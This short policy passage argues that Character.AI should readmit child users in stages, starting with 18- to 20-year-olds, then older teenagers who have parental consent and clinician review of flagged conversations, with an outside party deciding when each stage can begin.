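A service can pass its tests and still have a rare fault, so the developer should reopen it to a small group first, as it would with any corrected version. Children would have to be readmitted in stages. Character.AI could first look for harm among its 18- to 20-year-olds, then admit older teenagers with a parent's consent and have a clinician review the flagged conversations. The company would have a financial interest in moving quickly, so someone else should decide when each stage has gone well enough to begin the next.
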